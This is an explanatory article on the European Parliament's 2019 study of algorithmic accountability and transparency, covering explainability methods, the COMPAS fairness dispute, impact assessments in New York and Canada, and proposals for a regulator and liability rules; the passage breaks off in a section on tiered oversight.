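# The European Parliament's 2019 study on algorithmic accountability and transparency

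## The study and what it means by transparency and accountability

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) examines how governments can hold organisations accountable for decisions they make with the help of algorithms. Banks use algorithms to score borrowers, employers to sift job applications, and some American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People often cannot find out why a decision went against them, and some never learn that software was involved. The study covers the technical and social causes of this problem and closes with four policy options: public awareness, impact assessments for public bodies, oversight and liability for companies, and global coordination. It predates the EU's 2024 AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to risk.

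### Origin, authors and status

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) commissioned the study. STOA is a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who order expert studies on science and technology for their colleagues. It was founded in 1987 and has 27 members from 11 committees, according to *European Parliament*, a profile on the website of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices. Outside experts do most of STOA's research under contract.

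Eva Kaili, the Greek MEP who then chaired STOA, requested the study and a companion volume on the technical side, according to Mihalis Kritikos's *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?* (2019). Kritikos was the Parliament official in charge of both volumes. The research service had approached the authors directly at the start of 2018, as they recall in *Presentation of "A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency"*, a post on the UnBias project blog. They presented the report to MEPs on 25 October 2018 and finished the manuscript in March 2019. The European Parliament published it on 4 April 2019.

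Nine people wrote the study. Ansgar Koene, the main author, was a senior research fellow at Horizon Digital Economy Research at the University of Nottingham. Chris Clifton came from Purdue University, Yohko Hatada from EMLS RI, and Helena Webb, Menisha Patel, Caio Machado and Jack LaViolette from the University of Oxford. Rashida Richardson and Dillon Reisman worked at the AI Now Institute, whose proposal for algorithmic impact assessments takes up a good part of the study.

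The study is a literature review. Its authors searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for phrases such as "algorithmic governance", followed the citations, and added standards documents, government reports and journalism. They ran no experiments and audited no systems, so the cases in the study depend on the accuracy of the reporting behind them. Under the disclaimer on its opening pages, the authors are solely responsible for the content, which does not represent Parliament's official position.

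Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, wrote the companion study, *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (2019), which the European Parliament released a month earlier, on 5 March. They concentrate on the technology and define their terms more tightly. They define transparency as access to the code, design documents, parameters and training data for someone, though not necessarily the public. They treat explanations of what a system does with its inputs separately, as explainability. Koene and colleagues include both in transparency, along with other things, so the word often refers to different things in the two studies. The two teams differ less on policy, and both favour impact assessments and some form of certification. Castelluccia and Le Métayer rank accountability above transparency as a protection for individuals,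 because under accountability the operator must prove that a system meets its requirements. They are also warier of new law, and would wait until there has been a public debate and existing rules have proved insufficient.

### Two terms and their uses

Koene and colleagues define an algorithmic system as the algorithm, its data and the interface that together determine an outcome for the people affected. They define transparency as access to a chosen aspect of the system, and list seven aspects that someone might want to see. Transparency can be global, meaning insight into how the system treats any input, or local, meaning an explanation of one result.

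| Aspect | What an organisation might disclose |
|---|---|
| Data | The raw data, their sources, and how staff prepared them and checked them for bias |
| Algorithms | Tests against known answers, code reviews, bug reports, an analysis of how the software works |
| Goals | What the system aims at and in what order, such as safety before journey time in a self-driving car |
| Outcomes | What happens when the system is in use, such as the number of accidents |
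| Compliance | Whether the organisation meets the transparency duties it already has |
| Influence | Whether anyone has bent the process towards a result, for example by paying for a higher search ranking |
| Usage | Which personal data the system draws on, to personalise results or to train it |

The audience is a separate choice. An organisation could open its records to everyone, to a regulator's staff, to accredited researchers, or to forensic analysts who may or may not publish what they find. If a search engine company published its ranking criteria, for example, advertisers would exploit them and the results would get worse for everybody. Showing the criteria only to a few experts bound to secrecy avoids that, although one of them could leak the criteria.

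Koene and colleagues treat transparency as a means to other ends and do not assume it is good by default. Regulators need staff to supervise it, and companies need staff to comply. Disclosure can reveal trade secrets, and hackers can use it to attack a system or extract personal details from seemingly harmless data. A strict rule may also push developers towards algorithms that are easier to explain but perform worse, which is harmful in uses such as diagnosis. Koene and colleagues would therefore tolerate an opaque system if its benefits are clear and its risks are demonstrably small.

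A narrower disclosure is often enough. Activists tested commercial face recognition and discovered that it worked less well on darker-skinned women, and the publicity put pressure on the companies to improve it. This is an example of outcome transparency, where people can see what a system does without seeing how it works inside. It was easy to achieve because anyone could test the products. The public cannot test a police force's face recognition system in the same way, so the study suggests that a regulator may have to require a forensic analysis of the results.

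Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for a system, show that it meets its obligations and correct its failures. The accountable party is always a legal person, not the software, but it can be hard to identify which one. If a hiring program turns down too many women, the cause could be a programmer's typing error, a flaw in the training procedure, past discrimination reflected in the training data, or chance. The study cites the legal scholar Andrew Tutt for the view that telling these apart may be close to impossible. One company may also have sold the code, another the training data, and a third a package in which a human confirms each decision. Many small decisions, none serious enough to sue over, can also add up to a large effect on somebody's life.

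### Why publishing the code explains little

Publishing a secret algorithm, the obvious remedy, would not work for most modern software. It would work for a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, which is how people tend to picture algorithms and how some older expert systems run.

A credit-scoring program may have one module for a customer's payment history and another for her total debt. Paying off a loan helps her in the first module but can hurt her in the second, because the payments use up income. Each module makes sense alone, but their combined effect is hard to work out. Other programs repeat a loop until the numbers settle, and the final numbers are hard to predict from a single pass. Some programs decide a whole batch of cases together. For example, a university with a fixed number of places compares each applicant with all the others, so an applicant's file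 alone cannot fully explain her rejection.

Machine learning adds a step, because the programmer writes a procedure that builds a model from past data, and the model then produces the results. Reading the procedure shows how the model was built but not what it will do with a given applicant. Publishing the model itself is not much more informative. Koene and colleagues reproduce a machine-built decision tree for diagnosing breast cancer, which is about as simple as such models get, yet it returns to the same few cell measurements at different points with no obvious logic. Neural networks are far more complex, a claim Koene and colleagues support with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a mathematical measure of the variety of patterns that a family of models can fit. This is an odd measure to use here, since it captures flexibility rather than legibility, though hardly anyone would dispute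 the conclusion.

Releasing a model can also threaten privacy, because outsiders can sometimes recover personal data from it. Some companies replace their models many times a day, so an explanation could be out of date within hours.

### Ways to study behaviour

A regulator mostly wants to know whether a system's results are fair and lawful. This depends on how the system behaves, and there are several ways to study that without tracing every step inside it.

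Code review is the most traditional method, though it examines how a system is built more than how it behaves. Engineers check the design and source code against a list of requirements. The work is slow and expensive and exposes trade secrets, and with machine learning it can confirm only that the company built its model by a sound process. Input analysis is simpler, because the reviewer just lists everything the system receives. A program that never receives race or gender may be incapable of direct discrimination, although other inputs, such as a family's prison history, can act as proxies for them. Individuals can also check the inputs used in their own cases. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already entitles people to see the personal data that an organisation processes about them, and an incorrect entry may be enough to explain a wrong decision.

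Outcome statistics compare results across groups, but the analyst must know who belongs to which group, and data protection law discourages organisations from storing that information. The study suggests special test datasets, either synthetic or held securely by a regulator. These suit a fixed model better than one that keeps changing.

In sensitivity analysis, a tester changes one input at a time and watches the output. If a loan application fails and the same application with a different gender succeeds, the tester learns that gender affected the decision, without seeing any code. The method can miss interactions between inputs. An application with twenty yes-or-no attributes allows only twenty single changes but has more than a million possible combinations, and a system could pass every single-change test while treating one combination badly. The technique works well for people who want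 to know what they could do differently. The company behind FICO, the main American credit score, offers a commercial simulator that shows how paying down a debt or taking out a new card may change a customer's score.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) automates the idea for machine learning. It takes one prediction, generates many slightly altered versions of the input, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula, such as a linear regression, to those results. The formula's weights serve as the explanation, showing, for example, how much income and late payments each affected the prediction. LIME works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, but the formula holds only for inputs close to the original.

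Koene and colleagues' main technical finding from this survey is that meaningful transparency about how a modern system behaves is feasible, but meaningful transparency about how it reaches its results is hard to achieve. They add that legally requiring the latter could rule out advanced techniques in regulated fields. Even transparency about how a system behaves usually needs the participation of developers or operators, who may have to build the means of inspection into the system from the start and will not always want to help. Koene and colleagues expect extra testing costs, perhaps offset by cheaper maintenance later, and some loss of performance on other goals, but they give no figures for any of these.

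More recent work supports the finding for some methods better than for others. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested whether the inputs that LIME and a similar technique called SHAP rank highest drive a model's predictions, by deleting the top five and counting how many predictions changed. Deleting LIME's five changed 17.8% of predictions and deleting SHAP's changed 22.5%, compared with 5.2% for five inputs picked at random. So the rankings carry real information, at least for these six models on this one task, but someone who wants to know why a bank refused her in particular needs more than rankings that beat random choice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), a benchmark on other tabular data, found that LIME's explanations, with the settings tested, often failed to reflect what the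 model was doing.

Deliberate deception is a bigger problem for a regulator. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews studies of "fairwashing", in which a company presents reassuring explanations for a model that discriminates. Researchers have built discriminatory models that look fair when explained with either LIME or SHAP. Fairwashing can succeed even when the model's predictions are public, provided the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model directly. Statistics on what happened to real people are harder to fake in this way, which is a reason to give them more weight than explanations when the organisation under review has something to hide.

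### The COMPAS scores

The study's most instructive case is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to help decide on bail and sentences. Koene and colleagues describe the score as derived from 137 questions. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and was later renamed equivant, disputes this. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 journal article, stated that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and play no part in the prediction. Outsiders cannot readily check this because the company keeps the formula secret. When a defendant in Wisconsin challenged his sentence because he could not examine the method, the state's supreme court ruled in the Loomis case that knowing the score was sufficient transparency.

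Journalists at ProPublica learned more about COMPAS, even without its formula. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores from before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked for a new arrest within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted scores of 5 or above as "higher risk".

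| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

The case against COMPAS rests on the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Northpointe responded by citing the fourth row. In both groups, roughly 60% of the people labeled higher-risk went on to reoffend, so the label meant about the same thing for each. The study summarizes the dispute as "unequally wrong vs equally right", and both sides' calculations were correct.

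They could not both have had their way. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

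Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a group of 1,000 people reoffend, and that a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. The score correctly labels 300 of the 500 reoffenders high-risk. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone with that label, so 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders are also labeled high-risk, a false positive rate of 40%. In a second group of 1,000, only 30% reoffend, and the PPV and FNR are the same. The score correctly labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders high-risk and wrongly labels 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of about 17%. Nobody has treated the two groups differently, and the gap comes entirely from p, the share of people who reoffend.

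The identity explains only part of the gap in Broward County. On ProPublica's counts, if COMPAS had missed the same share of black reoffenders as white ones, with the PPV for black defendants unchanged, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about a third, well above the 23% for white defendants but well below the actual 45%. In addition, p measures new arrests, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the formula treats that as a higher rate of reoffending.

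Chouldechova also calculates how unequal error rates affect sentences. Suppose a court gives everyone labelled high-risk the longer of two terms and everyone else the shorter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the terms. With ProPublica's rates and terms a year apart, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend on average about two and a half months longer in custody than white defendants in the same position. A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but then two people with the same score could get different labels, and a label would no longer mean the same thing for both groups.

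Koene and colleagues conclude from this that no regulator should write a single statistical test of fairness into law. As a more modest first step, they ask organisations to disclose that they have chosen a measure of fairness. In the COMPAS affair, the public learned of such a choice from a newsroom's reporting and a rebuttal to it, after courts had been using the scores for years.

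## Impact assessments for public bodies and support for outside scrutiny

In their second policy option, Koene and colleagues ask EU member states to introduce algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs). Before adopting a system, a public authority would publish what it is for and whom it could harm, and the public could object. They want extra transparency from public bodies because public services often affect the weakest members of society. Governments also buy a lot of software, so their demands can change what vendors build. The first option would help people outside government use these disclosures through education, short notices, and support for journalists and whistleblowers.

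### Origin of the impact assessment

The AIA comes from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for American public agencies. Long passages of the study repeat that report almost word for word, and Dillon Reisman worked on both. The study is therefore not an independent test of the idea, and later experience in New York and Canada is better evidence.

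Algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) were modelled on the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies must write before major projects. Reisman and colleagues concede that these statements have not solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to the environment and informing the public. American courts require agencies only to study a project's effects and publish the findings, so an agency may still go ahead with a harmful project after doing both. An AIA would have the same weakness unless someone had the power to block the system being assessed.

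The GDPR already requires companies and public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But they do not have to publish the result, give outside researchers access to the system, or offer individuals a built-in way to challenge the assessment. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) would require all three. It could also cover systems that do not profile individuals, such as police software that predicts where crime will happen.

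### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a city wants to buy software to allocate places in its secondary schools. The software uses each family's ranked choices, home address and siblings' schools. It also predicts how likely a child is to stay at a school until the final year, and favours those who are likely to stay.

The city first publishes its definition of "algorithmic system", which determines what software needs an AIA, and takes comments on it. A very broad definition would cover the spell-checker that a civil servant runs on her notes, while a very narrow one could leave out important systems, such as Koene and colleagues' example of school allocation. If the city counted only software that decides without human involvement, for instance, it would exclude the school software because an official signs the final list. Koene and colleagues want the definition to cover a system's code,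 its data and the people who operate it.

Next, the city announces the planned system, with its purpose, scope, intended use and timetable. If it thinks the software needs no assessment, it records that decision in a public archive before anyone uses the software, so that residents can contest the exemption. Even a plain list of systems would save outsiders a lot of work. A media law class at the University of Maryland asked authorities in all fifty American states about the algorithms they used to assess criminal risk. Some officials did not know what the students were talking about, so the students had to explain.

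The city then assesses the software for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and publishes the results with a plan for fixing problems. It writes a detailed version for experts and a summary for everyone else. A careful assessment would do more than check whether the software uses ethnicity. It might find that children of renters get low "likely to stay" scores because their families move more often, and so lose places at popular schools. Koene and colleagues call this a harm of allocation. They also want authorities to look for harms of representation, where a system reinforces a group's low standing. For example, teachers who saw the scores might come to regard certain children as temporary. Officials easily miss harms to communities they do not belong to, so the city should talk to affected families before it writes the assessment.

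The fourth publication is a plan for outside researchers to examine the software once it is running, for example within six months of launch. They would often need the record of past allocations more than the source code, because explaining one child's rejection would not reveal a pattern across neighbourhoods. The city would keep a public log of who has access and why, let residents suggest researchers they trust, and expect the findings to be published openly, after a delay if necessary. Koene and colleagues warn that this work could become an "unfunded tax on researchers" and on the communities that help them, while in-house auditors may become too close to the people they audit. They suggest an independent oversight office or a fund to pay external auditors, but do not estimate what either would cost.

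After that, residents comment on the complete draft, and the city addresses their concerns before publishing the final version and its supporting documents. The city repeats the assessment on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years. A short update is enough if nothing important has changed, but a full review would be needed if the prediction model had been retrained.

Finally, residents can challenge a poor assessment, an exemption, or a failure to fix a problem they raised. They go to an oversight body first, then to court if the city refuses to act. Koene and colleagues want a challenge to be able to stop a system that fails to benefit the people it affects, but they reject any single statistical test of fairness and offer judges no other standard. For example, they do not say how a judge should rule on a school assignment system that gives renters' children fewer places at popular schools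 but gives more children overall their first choice.

### What the contract has to say

An authority can publish only what it knows about a system, and vendors often refuse to share information. In comments to New York City's task force on automated decisions, the AI Now Institute (2019) complained that vendors make broad proprietary claims, often with no evidence that an inspection would harm them competitively. Koene and colleagues would settle the matter before anyone signs. Under their terms, the vendor would:

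- waive trade secrecy over information about testing, performance and unequal effects on different groups
- supply datasheets, which record why and how someone collected each dataset and whether it disadvantages any group
- disclose known flaws, and any lawsuits that could affect the authority's use of the system
- provide explanations for the public and a technical manual covering the design and code
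- produce a test version and analyse how staff would interpret and act on its results
- promise not to bring legal claims against the authority or outsiders for testing or auditing the system

With a test version, the hypothetical city could rerun last year's applications and see who would have lost a place. The vendor could still keep some of its core methods secret, but not the system's existence, its purpose or the assessment results.

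Koene and colleagues also want a term that makes the authority the exclusive owner of all materials, processes and products, which goes too far for many purchases. Exclusive ownership is reasonable for custom software, but a company that sells the same product to fifty cities cannot give it to each of them. Koene and colleagues recognise that such procurement rules are vulnerable when a government wants to cut costs, because critics can present them as an avoidable expense.

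Contract terms do not help when there is no ordinary purchase. Reisman and colleagues recount that the data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its analytics platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the agreement lapse after journalists exposed it. Both AI Now's proposal and the study therefore require an AIA before use, however the authority obtained the system.

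### Literacy, notices, journalists and whistleblowers

Publishing an assessment achieves little if nobody outside the authority can understand it. Koene and colleagues conclude from earlier research that most people, including many judges and lawyers, struggle to evaluate algorithmic decisions. They recommend teaching "algorithmic literacy", which covers computational thinking, the role of data, and why it matters what a system optimises for. A parent who had learned this might ask whether the school software is designed to satisfy as many first choices as possible or to shorten journeys. She would still need information about the software itself, so they also recommend short standard notices, like nutrition labels or restaurant inspection scores, that state the type and degree of algorithmic processing behind a decision.

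Koene and colleagues recommend algorithm notices but describe no trial in which one helped anyone. Their own review also gives reasons to doubt that notices would work. Companies have never managed to explain clearly in their privacy policies what they do with personal data, which Koene and colleagues call a warning for algorithm notices. Too much detail also overwhelms readers.

The comparison with food is also weak. A parent who dislikes an allocation system cannot choose another, as a shopper can with food. Inspectors score restaurants, but an authority would presumably write its own notice. Notices may be more useful to journalists and researchers, who can collect and compare them, especially if each links to its underlying sources, as the study suggests.

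Journalists have uncovered much of what the public knows about harmful algorithms, often with help from insiders. Current and former Uber employees told *New York Times* reporters, and gave them documents showing, that the company used an algorithm to identify and evade regulators. A federal inquiry followed. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the program's purpose by testing the app. Koene and colleagues therefore want whistleblower protection to cover any violation of human rights. This would have widened the European Commission's proposal at the time.

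To support outside investigations, the study recommends providing reporters with computing facilities and technical experts, since few journalists can analyse an algorithm in depth. It does not discuss how reporters would stay independent of a government that pays for this help. It also recommends legal protection for people who breach copyright or terms of service in the public interest. Its claim that trade secret and copyright law prohibit reverse engineering of commercial software is too sweeping for the EU. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive lets people take apart a product they lawfully possess unless a valid restriction, such as a contract term, forbids it. Contracts often forbid this, so the proposed protection would still matter.

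Koene and colleagues suggest that newsrooms work together to vet stories that reveal how an algorithm works, as they did with the Panama Papers, to limit the harm such stories can do.

### New York's task force

New York City seemed likely to be an early test of the AIA. A task force set up by law to examine the city's automated decision systems was considering AI Now's proposal when Koene and colleagues were writing. City agencies were using algorithms to assess risks to children and to decide where to house prisoners, according to PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019). The task force's members worked for 18 months without pay.

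The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report that November. Its recommendations were advisory. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the members struggled to decide what counts as an automated decision system, which is the first step of an AIA. The city created an algorithms officer post to continue the work.

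Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-author of AI Now's 2018 proposal, said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information about its systems. In her view, the report could have been written without a task force. Rashida Richardson, a co-author of the European study, edited AI Now's critical "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019). She dismissed the new post as an effort by the mayor and the city "to seem like they did something", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Other task force members, including city officials, praised it as a first step.

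Whittaker and Richardson were not neutral, since they had promoted a stronger scheme. But if Whittaker is right about the stonewalling, it is a serious problem for the AIA, because the process depends on agencies describing their own systems, and residents who submit comments have less leverage than a task force established by law.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada went further and made algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) compulsory for its federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued in 2019, requires departments to complete an AIA before deploying any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. Systems still in testing are exempt.

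The Canadian AIA is a questionnaire. According to the 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, staff answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
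| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls into Level III, "high impact". If it also has 62 mitigation points, which is enough for the deduction, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II, "moderate impact". Higher levels have stricter requirements for human involvement and peer review. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review from Level II upwards, with at least one expert for Levels II and III.

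A department can earn the full discount without scoring any points for consultation, because the other 67 mitigation points make up 87% of the total. Staff who do not know an answer are also instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, this can make a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

Departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before they launch it. They must publish the final result online and update it on a schedule. The process covers several of AI Now's steps but includes no public comment period and no right to challenge an assessment. Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, call the process a "checklist-style" version of the idea.

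Departments were slow to comply at first. By February 2021, the only AIA submitted was the Treasury Board's own, according to *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021). About three years later, departments had published only 18, researchers wrote in *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* (The Conversation). Nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a World Privacy Forum review. More have appeared since, including one in August 2025 on facial recognition for passports.

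It is hard to tell how many AIAs are missing. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all of them and classed 86% as internal tools for efficiency. Many of these probably need no AIA, though a tool that only staff use can still influence a decision about an applicant. Some entries are only experiments. None of the main register fields that Das and colleagues list records whether a system has had an AIA, so dividing the number of AIAs by the number of entries would not give a compliance rate.

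Das and colleagues also found that departments' entries describe technical capabilities and vendors, but say little about how much discretion staff have, what training they need, or how they handle uncertain results, so a reader learns that a system exists but not how to contest it. Das and colleagues studied the descriptions but did not audit the systems. The register was also a first draft for public consultation, as the law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, so the government may still fill some of these gaps.

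### Scores and harms

Researchers at Data & Society, a New York research institute, had warned about such problems. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that assessors construct the "impacts" they assess, and that these can differ greatly from the harms people experience. Organisations tend to choose impacts they can easily measure and manage. Canada's questionnaire, for example, gives slightly more points to questions about data than to those about effects on people's rights, health and income. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) breaks impact assessment into ten components, including harms and redress, and examines how each can fail. Its guidance also applies to AI Now's version, which is detailed about publication but vague about what happens when an assessment turns out badly.

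Involving affected people earlier might reduce the gap between assessed impacts and actual harms. San José, California, ran a pilot that trained software to detect potholes and illegal dumping in street images, as well as tents and vehicles that people might be living in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how Data & Society staff worked with the city's privacy office on an assessment that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Officials filling in a questionnaire by themselves could easily have overlooked that a tent might be someone's home.

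The legal scholar Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) deals mainly with private companies. They know the most about their systems, so a regulator has to rely on their cooperation, and their wish to avoid liability will discourage frank assessments. He therefore expects AIAs to do little at first to make companies prevent harm. He still supports them because policymakers can learn from even imperfect documents how organisations build systems and where the problems lie. Public bodies have different incentives, but the Canadian record fits his view fairly well. There is little evidence so far that Canada's assessments have stopped harmful systems, though outsiders have been able to count, compare and criticise them.

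## Oversight and liability for companies, and rules across borders

Koene and colleagues do not want every company to complete the impact assessment they propose for public bodies. They argue that for most private software, the cost would be out of proportion to the risk. Their third policy option keeps assessments for the most dangerous systems and relies on a new regulator and liability law for the rest. Their fourth option covers cooperation and trade with countries outside the EU.

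### How much industry can do by itself

Koene and colleagues place the possible arrangements on a range, from customers and competitors keeping companies in check to the state making rules and punishing those who break them. The options in between are companies' own policies, industry-wide codes and co-regulation, in which the state and industry share the work of regulating.

According to the study, consumers can put little pressure on companies because they often do not know how an algorithm affects them and may have no good alternative. Personalised services improve as they gather data from more users, so the largest company tends to pull ahead. Business customers have more power. Unilever and Procter & Gamble pressed Google and Facebook to fix software that had placed their advertisements beside racist and terrorist content. But big advertisers usually act after a public embarrassment,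 to protect their brands.

A few companies, such as ORCAA, an algorithm-auditing firm set up by the writer Cathy O'Neil, sell remedies. Koene and colleagues consider this kind of investment marginal, and think much of it is made in the expectation that governments will soon demand transparency. If so, the market depends on regulation and cannot be relied on to replace it.

Companies also set rules for themselves, mostly under pressure. Google published a code of ethics for AI and dropped plans to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. A data broker that sells only to other businesses has less of a reputation to lose. Industry-wide codes are hard to enforce because programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to practise. These arguments rest on examples. The Google protest suggests that voluntary action sometimes works, but someone who has been refused a loan cannot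 count on the bank's programmers to protest.

The GDPR also leaves gaps, because its main rule on automated decisions covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human input. A clerk's involvement can therefore exempt a decision from the rule. France's 2016 Digital Republic Act also covers decisions in which software advises a human, but it applies only to public administration.

The study discusses co-regulation at more length. In this approach, either the state sets goals and industry works out the details, or industry writes the rules and the state gives them legal force, as with some of the certification behind the CE mark on products sold in the EU. The regulator needs fewer staff and less expertise, and unlike self-regulation, co-regulation comes with sanctions. Critics say that companies will use their inside knowledge to win weak standards, that established firms can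 write rules that keep out new ones, and that officials who negotiate in private may end up serving the industry. Under one such scheme, the Safe Harbour principles, American companies certified their own protection of Europeans' data until the European Court of Justice found the safeguards insufficient.

Koene and colleagues would give users an equal place in co-regulatory bodies and give those bodies a clear legal basis. They also accept that co-regulation is unsuitable where fundamental rights are involved. This is awkward for their third option, which relies on industry standards to certify systems that may well affect those rights.

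### The proposals behind the third option

The idea of a specialised regulator comes largely from Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which proposed an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Drug companies cannot fully predict what a medicine will do in the body, and sometimes cannot explain why it works. Aspirin, for example, was sold for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. The FDA can approve such medicines because it judges them by trials, and Tutt thinks an agency could judge opaque software in a similar way.

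His agency could publish standards, require disclosure, or forbid the sale of certain algorithms until it had approved them. It could also approve a product for limited use, such as a driving system for motorways only, and penalise anyone who sold it for other uses.

One of Tutt's sample standards would require a self-driving car to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence. If a car has fatal accidents at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in *m* hundred million miles is e^(−1.13*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.65. The developer would therefore need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, and more if one occurred. The developer might have to start the count again after a major software update.

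For hiring software, Tutt borrows a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines. If a program shortlists half of the men who apply, it should shortlist at least 40% of the women. Koene and colleagues could not easily adopt this rule because they oppose writing a single statistical test of fairness into law.

The link between certification and liability comes from Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Under his scheme, as Koene and colleagues summarise it, an expert agency certifies that a system is safe, which includes not discriminating. A company may sell an uncertified system, but everyone who designed, made or sold it faces strict joint and several liability, so a victim does not have to prove fault and can collect the full amount from any one of them. Certified systems carry only limited liability. Courts decide whether the system that caused the harm still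 matches the certified design, and how to divide the blame if several components contributed. If a negligence suit over a certified design succeeds, the agency publishes a report, as American investigators do after a plane crash. Scherer calls this an indirect form of regulation because a company can skip certification if it is willing to bear the risk.

These two proposals are based on different views of the courts. Tutt thinks lawsuits will be too slow to correct algorithms that fail rarely but badly, or that do harm over a long time, while Scherer gives lawsuits a central role. Koene and colleagues propose advance approval for the most dangerous systems and liability for less dangerous ones.

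### The regulator and its tiers

The new regulator would have six tasks:

- draw up and update a "threat matrix" that determines how much oversight a system needs
- work with existing regulators, such as data protection and consumer authorities, on how current law applies to algorithms
- identify standards and good practice that independent certifiers can use
- give people who do not know the legal system a place to go for help with a claim
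- audit the impact assessments of high-impact systems and approve or reject the proposed use
- investigate suspected violations of rights, whether in one decision or in a pattern of decisions

The matrix would consider a system's effect on human rights, the scale of its use and its field of application. It would also consider whether anyone can reverse the consequences, verify the system's behaviour or explain its decisions. This is an improvement on Tutt's proposed scale of complexity, which runs from fixed instructions to self-improving AI. A simple points formula for prison sentences would rank at the bottom of his scale, although it could do far more damage than a very complex program that recommends films.

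Koene and colleagues describe the tiers one way in their explanatory text and another way in their formal recommendations.

| Impact | Explanatory text | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible | An AIA, which the company may submit in confidence; the regulator approves or rejects the use | An AIA similar to the one for public bodies |
| Medium and irreversible | Certification could be compulsory for some systems just below the AIA threshold | Strict liability, which the company can reduce through certification |
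| Low or easily reversed | The company accepts greater liability in exchange for less disclosure and assessment | No specific duty |

In the explanatory text, extra liability can replace assessment in low-risk cases, while the recommendations apply strict liability to medium-risk ones. Neither version makes clear how to classify harm that is severe but reversible, such as a bank's software freezing a family's account for a month.

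### A car, an insurer and a music service

A driverless car would go in the top tier because deaths are irreversible. The manufacturer would have to submit an AIA and get approval before launching the car. Koene and colleagues see a problem with advance approval, because some systems keep learning after release. They also point out that a fleet could reduce total deaths while poor people made up a disproportionate share of those still killed. An average like the one in Tutt's sample standard would not show this, so the AIA would need to cover who dies as well as how many.

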